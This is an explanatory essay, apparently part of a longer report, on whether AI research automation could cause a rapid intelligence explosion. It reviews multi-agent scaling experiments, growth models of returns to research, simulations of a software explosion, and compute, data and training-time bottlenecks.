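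They expect the next leap to come from eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents. An *agent* is an AI system that can take a series of actions toward a goal. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy part of the problem and combine the results, and each copy could do the same with its own part. The economist Glen Weyl has a related view. According to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he considers corporations, democracies and religions to be superintelligences already, because they can do things that no individual can.

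This vision doesn't require the change to be slow. Language and writing transformed human life over many generations, but people had to teach them to one another, and an agent can copy itself much faster than a person can train an apprentice. Evans and colleagues also use "intelligence explosion" loosely enough to say that it has already begun. They are forecasting who will do the thinking, so their essay has little bearing on whether years of AI progress will fit into months.

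### Models that argue with themselves

Part of their evidence comes from inside individual AI models. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, gave 8,262 problems to two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to several ordinary models. They then had another AI model look for signs of conversation in the written reasoning. The share of answers in which the model asked and answered its own questions was about 35 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3, a closely related ordinary model, and the share in which it switched perspective was 21 points higher. Both comparisons adjust for the fact that reasoning models write more.

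To test whether such conversation improves reasoning, the researchers experimented on a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They found a pattern in its internal activity that tends to accompany expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!", and strengthened it while the model attempted 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. In each puzzle, the model had to combine a few numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, while suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

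They also trained a small model on these puzzles and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. It began to question and contradict itself more as its accuracy climbed from almost nothing to about 58%. In another experiment, they first showed models correct solutions written as either dialogues or monologues. After 40 steps of further training, the model shown dialogues solved about 38% of the puzzles, compared with 28% for the model shown monologues. With a different small model, the scores after 150 steps were 40% and 18%.

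This is good evidence that a habit of self-questioning helps these models with these puzzles, but weaker evidence that the benefit is social. Strengthening the pattern also made the model check its results much more often, which might explain much of the gain. The researchers had chosen the pattern carefully, and boosting a random conversational pattern improved accuracy by only about four percentage points more than boosting a random unrelated one. Kim, Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the training experiments used very small models.

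Members of a research community also know different things, use different equipment and can refuse to believe each other, whereas the "voices" in DeepSeek-R1's internal debate all come from one model with the same training. If arguing with oneself works as well as arguing with other people, that supports the case for a sharp break, since a single system could contain much of the society it needs.

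### When do more agents help?

The network scientist Petter Holme admires Evans's work but doubts that socializing AI agents will produce a collective superintelligence. In the blog post *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, he argues that groups also suffer from collective stupidity, and he cites the diminishing returns of academic science as a sign that collective intelligence does not scale well. Collective intelligence and collective stupidity might now cancel out, leaving both people and AI agents facing "a wall of stupidity." Holme does not claim to know this, and he suggests that researchers stop relying on analogies with human society and find out.

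Several groups have begun to do so. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of AI model, task and team structure, with up to four agents. They gave teams and single agents the same total budget, so a team could not win just by using more computing power. Results varied widely. On financial analysis, single agents scored 35% on average, and teams with a coordinator scored 63%. One agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third looked at operations.

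On a planning task in the video game Minecraft, single agents scored 57%, and teams scored between 17% and 35%. To build a wall from a stone called diorite, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see, so only the third had useful work. Across all the tasks, the average effect of using a team was almost exactly zero.

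Teams also tended to do worse than single agents on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is rough and comes from small teams with a fixed budget, so it is only weak evidence that teams will matter less as AI improves. A company with enough computing power for 20 million AI researchers could not usefully spend all of it on one agent. It would have to run many, and would need to know how much the additional ones contribute.

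The answer depends partly on how much of the work they can do at the same time. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, compared teams of AI agents with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science. If agents can share out a fraction *p* of the work and someone has to do the rest in sequence, then *n* agents can speed it up by at most:

1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *n*)

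Five agents can finish a project up to 3.6 times as fast as one agent if 90% of the work can be shared, but only up to 1.2 times as fast if 20% can be. No number of agents could make the first project go more than ten times as fast. The same limit applies to the ten-week research project in which people still need one week for their part.

The researchers gave sets of 20 programming tasks to teams of up to five agents. When they assigned the tasks in advance, the median speedup over a single agent was 1.36. When the agents divided up the work themselves, it was 0.88, so a typical team was slower. Agents overwrote each other's files and started tasks before finishing the ones they depended on. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. Agents also used many tokens to communicate. On mostly sequential work, teams with assigned tasks used almost six times as many tokens as a single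 agent and finished only 13% faster. One advantage of self-organized teams was that faster agents could pick up work from slower ones.

A team also gains little if its members all think alike. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured this in groups of up to 30 agents. (The Ringelmann effect is the tendency of people in larger groups to contribute less each.) They used a formula from survey statistics to convert *N* agents whose answers have a correlation of *ρ* into an equivalent number of independent agents:

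*N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

On hard multiple-choice questions, the correlation among debating copies was about 0.85, so 30 of them provided about as much variety as 1.2 independent agents. On mathematical word problems, 30 copies that could not see each other's answers were equivalent to about six independent agents, and debate reduced this to 1.8. Only mixing different AI models removed the ceiling; changing how the agents communicated did not.

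The formula implies that a million copies would be worth no more than 100 independent thinkers, even if the correlation were only 0.01. However, it describes agents that all answer the same question. A company would give its copies different questions, so their thinking alike would matter much less. Agreement is also not a problem when the answer is right. In addition, these experiments used fairly small models.

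Results on research tasks are more encouraging. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) compared teams of one, three, five and seven agents on 16 research tasks and found that larger teams generally did better, though at a higher cost. With one model, however, a team of three outperformed a team of five. The paper concludes that a small team that learns well from its past work can beat a larger one in the long run, which fits the research on cumulative culture. By contrast, *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) concludes that when agents work with a user, the burden of proof is on those who want a team.

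These studies make it hard to believe that a million copies would do a million times the work of one, but they are much less informative about how far short the total would fall. The largest group had 30 members, the models are no longer the best available, and the agents worked together only briefly, on tasks set by someone else. Human scientists, by contrast, have had centuries to develop specialties, peer review and ways of dividing up a field.

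### Does social knowledge have to grow slowly?

Knowledge could be social and still grow quickly. A stock exchange is a social institution, and its prices can change within milliseconds. The research on collective brains gives no reason why a society of AI researchers would be slow. AI researchers could exchange findings in seconds, and one could send a file to a million others without losing a word. They would also start with most of the human record. They would far surpass any human community in interaction and accurate transmission, two of the three things that help a society innovate.

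Copies of a single model would lack diversity. A company could reduce the problem by training several different models, but each would need its own expensive training run, and competitors are unlikely to share their models. It could also let its copies specialize. If 1,000 copies each spent a month on a different problem and remembered what they learned, they would end the month knowing different things. It is an open question whether they would also have different ideas. If they would not, the gradual view is much stronger.

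The need to check results could also slow progress. Scientists cannot safely build on a finding until someone has tested it, and a copy with the same blind spots is a poor judge of the original's work. In experiments by Kim, Gu and colleagues, agents that worked separately and only pooled their output succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 47% for single agents. Some checks are very quick, such as timing a program to see whether it runs twice as fast, but it takes much longer to find out whether a new line of research was worth pursuing.

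A lack of trust could slow progress even when the results are correct. If managers insist on understanding each discovery before their company acts on it, progress again has to wait for people to read and think. That would be a sensible precaution, but a company that feared losing to a competitor might abandon it.

In most sciences, the best argument for the gradual view is that institutions are slow. Laboratories, clinical trials and journals all take time, and even mathematicians have to absorb the proofs that AI gives them. An AI company can improve its own software without most of these delays. It can adopt a better training method as soon as its experiments show that it works, before anyone outside has heard of it. The social nature of knowledge is therefore a better reason to doubt that AI could transform medicine in a year than to doubt that it could transform AI research. Arguing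 for gradual acceleration within the company requires a more specific reason, such as copies of the AI running out of different ideas or experiments taking too long.

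## Would AI research that feeds on itself speed up or fade?

When AI systems do AI research, each improvement they make gives their company more or better researchers for the next round. But it also uses up an idea, and the next one is usually harder to find. Progress speeds up if the first effect is stronger and fades if the second is.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives a simple example. It was published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. Suppose a company's computers can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the company knows enough to run two AI researchers on the same computers. If doubling the number again takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the next doubling takes 18 papers, the four researchers need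 four and a half months. Each doubling takes 50% longer than the last, so progress fades.

Now suppose the number of papers needed for each doubling rises by only half each time, from 2 to 3 to 4.5. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. If this continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the number of papers needed grows more slowly than the number of researchers.

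### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones published a more general version in 1995 to describe how research improves technology in a whole economy. Applied to AI, his equation is:

rate of improvement = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

- *A* is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work a company's AI does with a given amount of computing power. The left side of the equation is the speed at which *A* rises.
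- *L* is the amount of research labor.
- *δ* (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is.
- *λ* (lambda) describes what additional researchers contribute. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work.
- *β* (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. The higher it is, the more each past improvement slows the next one.

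Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency, *δ* × *L*^*λ* ÷ *A*^*β*. Suppose *λ* and *β* are both 1 and the number of researchers stays the same. Every time efficiency doubles, its growth rate halves, so if the first doubling takes a year, the second takes two years and the third takes four. To keep doubling efficiency every year, the company would have to double its research staff every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the total staff of leading AI companies grew at about that pace, two- to threefold a year, between 2023 and 2025.

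Once AI can do all the research, a company no longer has to hire. Its research labor is its computing power, *C*, multiplied by the efficiency of its software, so *L* = *C* × *A*. Putting this into the equation gives:

growth rate = *δ* × *C*^*λ* × *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

If computing power stays constant, only *A* changes. Each improvement then raises the growth rate if *λ* is greater than *β*, and lowers it if *λ* is less than *β*. Researchers usually compare the two using the ratio *r* = *λ* ÷ *β*, which they call the *returns to research*. This is the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. In the example with the papers, *r* is about 0.6 when progress fades and about 1.7 when it speeds up.

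The table shows results for several values of *r*, with *β* set to 1. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, the growth rate is 10^(*r* − 1) times its starting value. The last column is based on an assumed first doubling time of one month.

| *r* | Growth rate after a tenfold gain | Each doubling compared with the last | Time to a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 times | 23% longer | 30 months |
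| 1.0 | unchanged | the same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 1.6 times | 13% shorter | 6 months |
| 1.9 | 7.9 times | 46% shorter | 2 months |

Progress can be fast even as it slows. Eth and Davidson describe a case with *r* at 0.7 and a higher *β*, in which each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. If the first takes a month, efficiency rises about 30-fold in a little under a year. They think the best AI systems now improve at roughly that rate, counting better hardware and growing budgets. But the improvement in this case would start with AI that could already do everything human AI researchers do, so a year of it might be enough for a sharp break.

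### Are the returns to research above 1?

Economists have good evidence that ideas do get harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues studied fields including farming, medicine and computer chips, and found that keeping up the old pace of progress took more and more research. By the time of the study, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

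The same figures for chips imply a high *r*, which leaves an intelligence explosion possible. Over roughly four decades, research effort doubled a little more than four times while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, so *r* was about 5. Progress in chips did not feed on itself because chips were not doing the research. If each doubling in transistors had also doubled the number of chip researchers, progress would have accelerated enormously.

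However, the figure for chips is not directly comparable with one for AI software. Chan and colleagues point out that Bloom and colleagues measured research by spending, which pays for equipment as well as people. In an explosion driven by software alone, labor would grow while the stock of computers stayed about the same, so *r* would be lower.

To estimate *r* for software, researchers compare how fast efficiency has grown with how fast the number of researchers has grown. The best data are on computer vision (AI that deals with images), for which Eth and Davidson cite an Epoch AI estimate of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimization method), 1.6 for the amount of data that AI needs to learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

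More recent estimates come from Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r* in three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% ranges are much wider: 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. In two of the three areas, the data are consistent with progress either speeding up or fading. Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize.

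These estimates measure research labor by counting the authors who publish in each area, so they miss ideas from neighboring fields and the research that companies keep secret, which now includes much of their best work. The real *r* is lower than estimated if this uncounted research grew faster than the number of authors, and higher if it grew more slowly.

The estimates may also credit researchers with progress that came from growing computing power. But most leave out improvements that come after a model's main training, such as better ways of using tools. They also measure how efficiently a company can train a model, although the number of AI researchers it can run depends on how efficiently it can use the trained model.

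These corrections are large enough to determine whether the research speeds up or fades. Eth and Davidson guess that *r* is currently between 1 and 4, but lower this to between 0.5 and 2 for a company whose computing power has stopped growing.

### What happens if the central estimates are right?

Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress would accelerate if the estimates held. Averaged over the three areas, *λ* is 1.40 and *β* is 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of efficiency makes the growth rate 2^0.39, or about 1.31, times as high, and the next doubling takes only 76% as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, nine doublings take:

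4.5 months × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks. The calculation leaves out all bottlenecks and any jump in speed when AI takes over the research.

The result depends heavily on *λ* staying at 1.40 when a company adds millions of AI researchers. Jones assumed *λ* was at most 1, since people working at the same time get in each other's way. If *λ* fell to 1 with that many researchers and *β* stayed at 1.01, *r* would be 0.99 and progress would fade very slightly. The doubts about whether a million copies would have different ideas therefore apply to *r* too.

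### Do the growth assumptions lack support?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent than people. He points out that ideas get harder to find, that a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process, and that physical limits eventually stop all growth. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess. He thinks a claim this extraordinary needs strong evidence, and he does not find it in the best-known philosophical defenses, by David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom.

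Some of these objections have good answers. The growth model already allows for ideas getting harder to find, and chips show that *r* can still be well above 1. The point about chess depends on the choice of scale. Ord explains that a chess rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, so a program whose rating rises steadily is improving exponentially when measured by its odds of beating a fixed opponent.

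Physical limits will eventually stop the growth, but they may be far away. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect them just above the level of the first AI that can replace human researchers. People are probably just the first beings on Earth intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent beings possible. That first AI will also probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up, so there should be plenty of room to make training more efficient.

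Thorstad's demand for evidence is harder to answer. The estimates of *r* are more evidence than Chalmers or Bostrom had, but they come from a few narrow areas, and most of the ranges include values below 1. However, Thorstad attacks a stronger claim than a sharp break requires. A sharp break requires rapid progress for about a year, not growth over many orders of magnitude.

### A simulation of the first year

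In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and his colleague Tom Houlden tried to estimate how far the process would go. They imagined a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, so its research labor grows 900-fold. Its computing power stays constant, and its managers never pause to check for danger or to understand what the AI has found.

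Three numbers largely determine what happens next:

- **The initial speed-up.** Software progress immediately becomes between 2 and 32 times as fast as in recent years, with a median of 8.
- **The returns to research.** *r* starts between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- **The distance to the limits.** Software can improve by between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude before it can get no better. At recent rates, that is 6 to 16 years of AI progress. *r* falls steadily along the way and reaches zero at the limit.

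A fourth number, for how much researchers working in parallel get in each other's way, matters less. Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with random values from these ranges. At least three years of AI progress took place within one year in 57% of the runs, and at least ten years of progress in 18%. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT.

Davidson and Houlden reach the median *r* of 1.2 by adjusting a figure of 1.4 from computer vision. They double it to 2.8 because better training makes AI more capable as well as cheaper, and raise it to 4 for improvements after training. They then lower it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer be inventing methods for ever larger computers. They subtract another 0.5 because software will be closer to its limits by the time AI takes over the research. Each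 step is reasonable, but several are little more than guesses. Without the doubling for capability, the same steps would end at about 0.6, and progress would fade from the start.

Critics complain that guesses like these drive the result and that the mathematics makes it look more solid than it is. The clearest example is the distance to the limits. Davidson and Houlden suggest that better data could make learning 3 to 300 times as efficient, but they give no strong reason why it could not be 3,000 times. They largely accept this criticism, calling the distance a "massive remaining uncertainty" and saying that nobody should trust the exact numbers. When Davidson allowed for software to improve by up to six more orders of magnitude, the chance of making ten years of progress in one year rose by roughly ten percentage points, while the chance of making three years of progress in one hardly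 changed.

The initial speed-up matters even more. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has produced half of recent AI progress and better computers the other half. To fit three years of total progress into one year, software alone would therefore have to improve six times as fast as it has recently. The range they chose for the initial speed-up gives a 60% chance that it is more than sixfold. Fitting ten years of progress into one would require a twentyfold speed-up, which has a 17% chance. The final results are almost the same, at 57% and 18%. The feedback loop evidently speeds up progress in some runs and lets it fade in others, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

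The headline results therefore mostly reflect an estimate of how much faster research would go with 900 times as much labor. That estimate rests partly on a survey of only five AI researchers, who expected overall progress to become between 2 and 20 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden also use a version of Jones's equation, which gives only a 15-fold speed-up in software progress because the model assumes that much of the added labor would go to waste.

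### Could growth become infinite?

If *r* is above 1, Jones's equation implies that efficiency becomes infinite on a particular date. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line, called a vertical asymptote. Probably nobody expects this to happen literally, but much of the drama in the idea of an intelligence explosion comes from this prediction. Ord shows that the prediction depends on a simplification.

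Ord writes the growth equation as *kA*^*r*, where *k* is a constant. His *r* is the exponent 1 + *λ* − *β*, not the ratio *λ* ÷ *β*. The exponent is above 1 exactly when the ratio is, but the two can otherwise differ. With Davidson and Houlden's median values, the ratio is 1.2 and the exponent is 1.05.

An exponent above 1 always leads to a vertical asymptote, but growth can be faster than exponential without having one. If the rate of improvement is *A* × log(*A*), for example, the growth rate keeps rising, yet efficiency stays finite on every date. This could happen if the number of AI researchers grew in proportion to *A* and each one became slightly more productive as their number grew.

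More importantly, Ord argues that AI improves in steps rather than continuously. A company must design, train and deploy a new system before that system can help build the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time*. Even if each generation is a thousand times better than the last, a company can complete only a limited number in a year, so AI's capabilities will still be finite at the end of it.

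To reach a vertical asymptote, the company would have to fit infinitely many generations into a finite time, so the generation time would have to shrink toward zero quickly enough to keep the total finite. If the generations take two years, one year, six months and so on, they all fit into four years. If they take one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total grows without limit, even though the generation time still shrinks toward zero.

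Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can rewrite its own instructions in seconds, but such improvements soon run out if the underlying model stays the same. Training a new model takes months, and developing a new way to manufacture chips can take decades. He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI shortened the generation time, settle at a much faster exponential rate once that time could get no shorter, and then level off as AI approached its limits.

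Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. He compares how much an improvement helps later research with how much harder that research has become, and expresses the result as a number like the reproduction number epidemiologists use for infections. When this number is above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next, but they multiply by at most that number each cycle, however much research the company does. If the number is 1.5 and a cycle takes three months, the effect of an early improvement grows at most about fivefold in a year.

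None of this rules out a sharp break. Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring many of the same dangers. His argument is a good reason to ignore predictions of infinite growth and to closely track how long each new AI system takes to build.

### Is the loop strong enough already?

Most of these models begin when AI has taken over all the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether AI progress is already in *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning it would keep getting faster even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. According to Chan and colleagues, an explosion driven by software alone would require such acceleration.

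The calculation uses *elasticities*. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%. If a lab hires 1% more researchers and publishes 0.5% more papers, the elasticity is 0.5. In the feedback loop here, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and more research produces better algorithms. Multiplying the elasticities of these three steps gives the strength of the loop.

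Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is:

returns to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × 6.5 > 1

They set the returns to research at 1, meaning that 1% more research effort makes algorithms 1% more efficient. The 6.5 means that a 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points to the index, and a tenfold gain adds about 15 points. The condition then holds if each point increases research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. At exactly that level, a 1% gain in efficiency would lead to 1% more research effort, which would produce another 1% gain, and the process would only just sustain itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had raised its research productivity by more than about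 15%.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025 that scores 16 points lower. At that time, it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. On these figures, a 1% improvement in algorithms would lead to a further improvement of about 0.6%, then 0.3%, and so on until the effect died out.

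Every number in this calculation is weak, and some errors could reverse the result. The figure for returns to research is based on estimates that algorithmic efficiency and research effort each triple every year. If efficiency instead grows tenfold a year, as another estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues has it, the returns would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the observed 9%. But research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, which would lower the returns. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months, though nobody outside the company knows how much of its research spending that represents.

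The figure of 6.5 comes from the relationship between a model's training compute and its score. Using it here assumes that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. That may be wrong, because some algorithms help only in very large training runs.

The fourfold gain is probably the weakest input. It comes from employees' reports of their own productivity, and it refers to Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16-point gap is between two other models. Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, which would mean only 2% to 4% per point. Even an accurate figure for engineers would overstate the gain in research effort, because research also needs computing power for experiments.

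The 9% figure is also an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful. Suppose the first 12 points doubled engineers' output and the last four doubled it again. The average would still be 9% per point, but each of the last four points would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

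Crossing the threshold might also bring only a short burst of progress, because AI may be good at improving one part of the process and poor at improving the rest. For instance, if a program runs at half the speed its chip allows, even a perfect AI engineer can only double that speed. Ord adds that measurements over a limited period can never prove that an explosion is under way, because the measured relationship may change at higher levels of capability.

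Finally, the calculation treats AI development as a single loop, but several companies do this research and learn from one another. In Burtsev's model, improvements can grow across an industry even when they would fade inside every company. For example, each improvement at one of two companies might lead to 0.6 further improvements at the same company and 0.5 at its competitor. Each company's progress would fade in isolation, but when they learn from each other, one improvement at each leads to 1.1 at each in the next round, and progress accelerates. The acceleration would end if both companies stopped these ideas from spreading through secrecy.

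## Could computing power, data and waiting time hold AI research back?

When ideas get harder to find, each step of progress takes more work than the last, but a company can still make the next step by adding researchers. A *bottleneck*, by contrast, is an input or task that limits overall progress no matter how much the other inputs grow. If writing code and waiting for experiments each take half of a project's time, AI that writes code ten times as fast would speed up the whole project only 1.8 times, and even instant coding would only double its speed.

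### Experiments need computers

AI researchers test ideas by training models and measuring how well they perform. The computing power used for this is called *experimental compute*, to distinguish it from the computing power that trains or runs a released model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing power in 2024 on experiments and only 10% on the final training of its models. If 20 million AI researchers joined such a company, they would have to share its computers.

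How much a shortage of computing power would slow AI research depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. A researcher who thinks harder can design a better experiment, run a smaller one or reject a bad idea without testing it. Economists use the *elasticity of substitution* to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, enough research labor can make up for a shortage of computing power, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually holds back research however many researchers there are.

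Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. If the companies responded by using far more of it per researcher, that suggests computing power and researchers are good substitutes. The data consist of 27 observations, each giving one company's staff, wages, chip rental prices and training compute for one year.

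Whitfill and Wu's answer depended on how they counted computing power. When they counted all research computing power alike, the elasticity was 2.58, meaning that when wages rose by 1% relative to the price of computing power, the companies used about 2.6% more computing power per researcher. That would allow an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips.

They then counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest model. These experiments became more expensive over time because the largest models grew faster than the price of computing power fell. The elasticity estimate was now −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

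The data are too weak to settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for experimental compute over time, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio a news outlet had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate is also uncertain. It fell to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when they calculated the price of computing power differently.

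Even if computing power is a bottleneck, it may not be a tight one. In a blog post, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers an elasticity of about 0.83. At that value, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. If labor and computing power start with equal weight and progress is proportional to research effort, the highest possible speed-up for an elasticity *σ* below 1 is:

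2^(*σ* ÷ (1 − *σ*))

This gives a speed-up of about 30-fold for an elasticity of 0.83, but only 2-fold for 0.5 and none for zero. A 30-fold speed-up would probably be enough for a sharp break, and a doubling would not.

Ho and Whitfill examine an elasticity of exactly 1. In that case there is no ceiling, but labor contributes only in proportion to its share of research spending, which they put at about a third. This cuts their central estimates of *r*, the returns to research, from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, so progress would fade without new chips.

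Small experiments could relieve the shortage. If a test on a model a thousandth of the full size reliably predicts results at full size, the same chips can test a thousand times as many ideas. Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed advantage like this does not change whether progress keeps accelerating. It could still bring a large burst of progress, and a year of rapid progress would be enough for a sharp break. Chan and colleagues say that researchers can already make some predictions from very small models, and that further research could plausibly improve these predictions.

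Ho and Whitfill think experiments are the most promising way to find out how tight the limit is. A company could give randomly chosen researchers larger or smaller computing budgets and compare how much they discover. It could also check how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Only a few organizations can afford the largest tests, and Ho and Whitfill doubt that experiments will settle the whole question. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper first step, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

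### Do better algorithms need bigger training runs?

A small experiment can mislead if an idea helps only in large models. According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of this gain, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed innovations from a small model and measured how much more computing power it then needed to reach the same performance. They found that these innovations together made the small model only 7.9 times as efficient as an older design, and they estimate that those they did not test add less than another factor of ten.

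Much of the missing gain seems to come from innovations that help large models more than small ones. The most important is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. It needed about an eighth as much computing power as its predecessor, the LSTM, to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth as much to reach a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the training runs of 2023 and estimated a 352-fold advantage. Developers also learned to balance model size and the amount of data better, which helped large models most. With smaller innovations included, the total gain came to 3,360-fold. The transformer and the better balance account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

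These results suggest that a company whose training runs stopped growing would lose much of the benefit of new algorithms. It might also overlook an advance as important as the transformer, because such an advance could look unremarkable in a small test. But the models in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, so the figures for 2023 are a long extrapolation. The study also ends before reasoning models arrived.

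Cunningham and colleagues use a simple formula to show what an extreme dependence on scale would mean. Researchers usually assume that AI capability is *A* × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. The alternative is:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

The term min(*A*, *T*) is the smaller of *A* and *T*. If both are 100, capability is 10,000 under either formula. If AI researchers then raise *A* to 1,000 while the company keeps the same computers, the usual formula gives 100,000, but the alternative still gives 10,000. The better algorithms help only once *T* grows too, and capability reaches a million when *T* is also 1,000.

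They also give a reason to doubt that the future will look like this. Companies may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because they kept buying more computers. A company stuck with the same chips would have a strong reason to look for algorithms that get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do. Past progress shows little about how many such algorithms remain to be found.

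### Why some kinds of data run out sooner

Companies trained earlier models mostly on text from the internet and on examples written by experts. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for an AI that is better than they are.

One way around this is to let models produce their own training data. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the results, and the model learns from the attempts that succeeded. This works well in mathematics and programming, where checks are fast and reliable. In biology, a check might require a slow and expensive experiment whose result is hard to interpret.

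AI research is closer to programming, because an AI can change a training program and measure whether the model learns faster. But some questions in AI research can't be tested so quickly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets much better at optimizing algorithms but not at developing taste or vision, or at most other work. This would not be a sharp break in research capability, because research also involves choosing worthwhile questions. But it could lead to a sharp break if, for instance, the AI discovered how to learn a new skill from very few examples.

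Researchers also disagree about how much past progress came from better data. If most of it did, Ho and Whitfill would consider a software-driven explosion less likely. Cleaning up internet text seems to help only once, but companies may be able to automate much of the work of creating practice problems for AI.

### Waiting for training runs

Some research takes time even with plenty of computers and data. Ho and Whitfill imagine infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The copies could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

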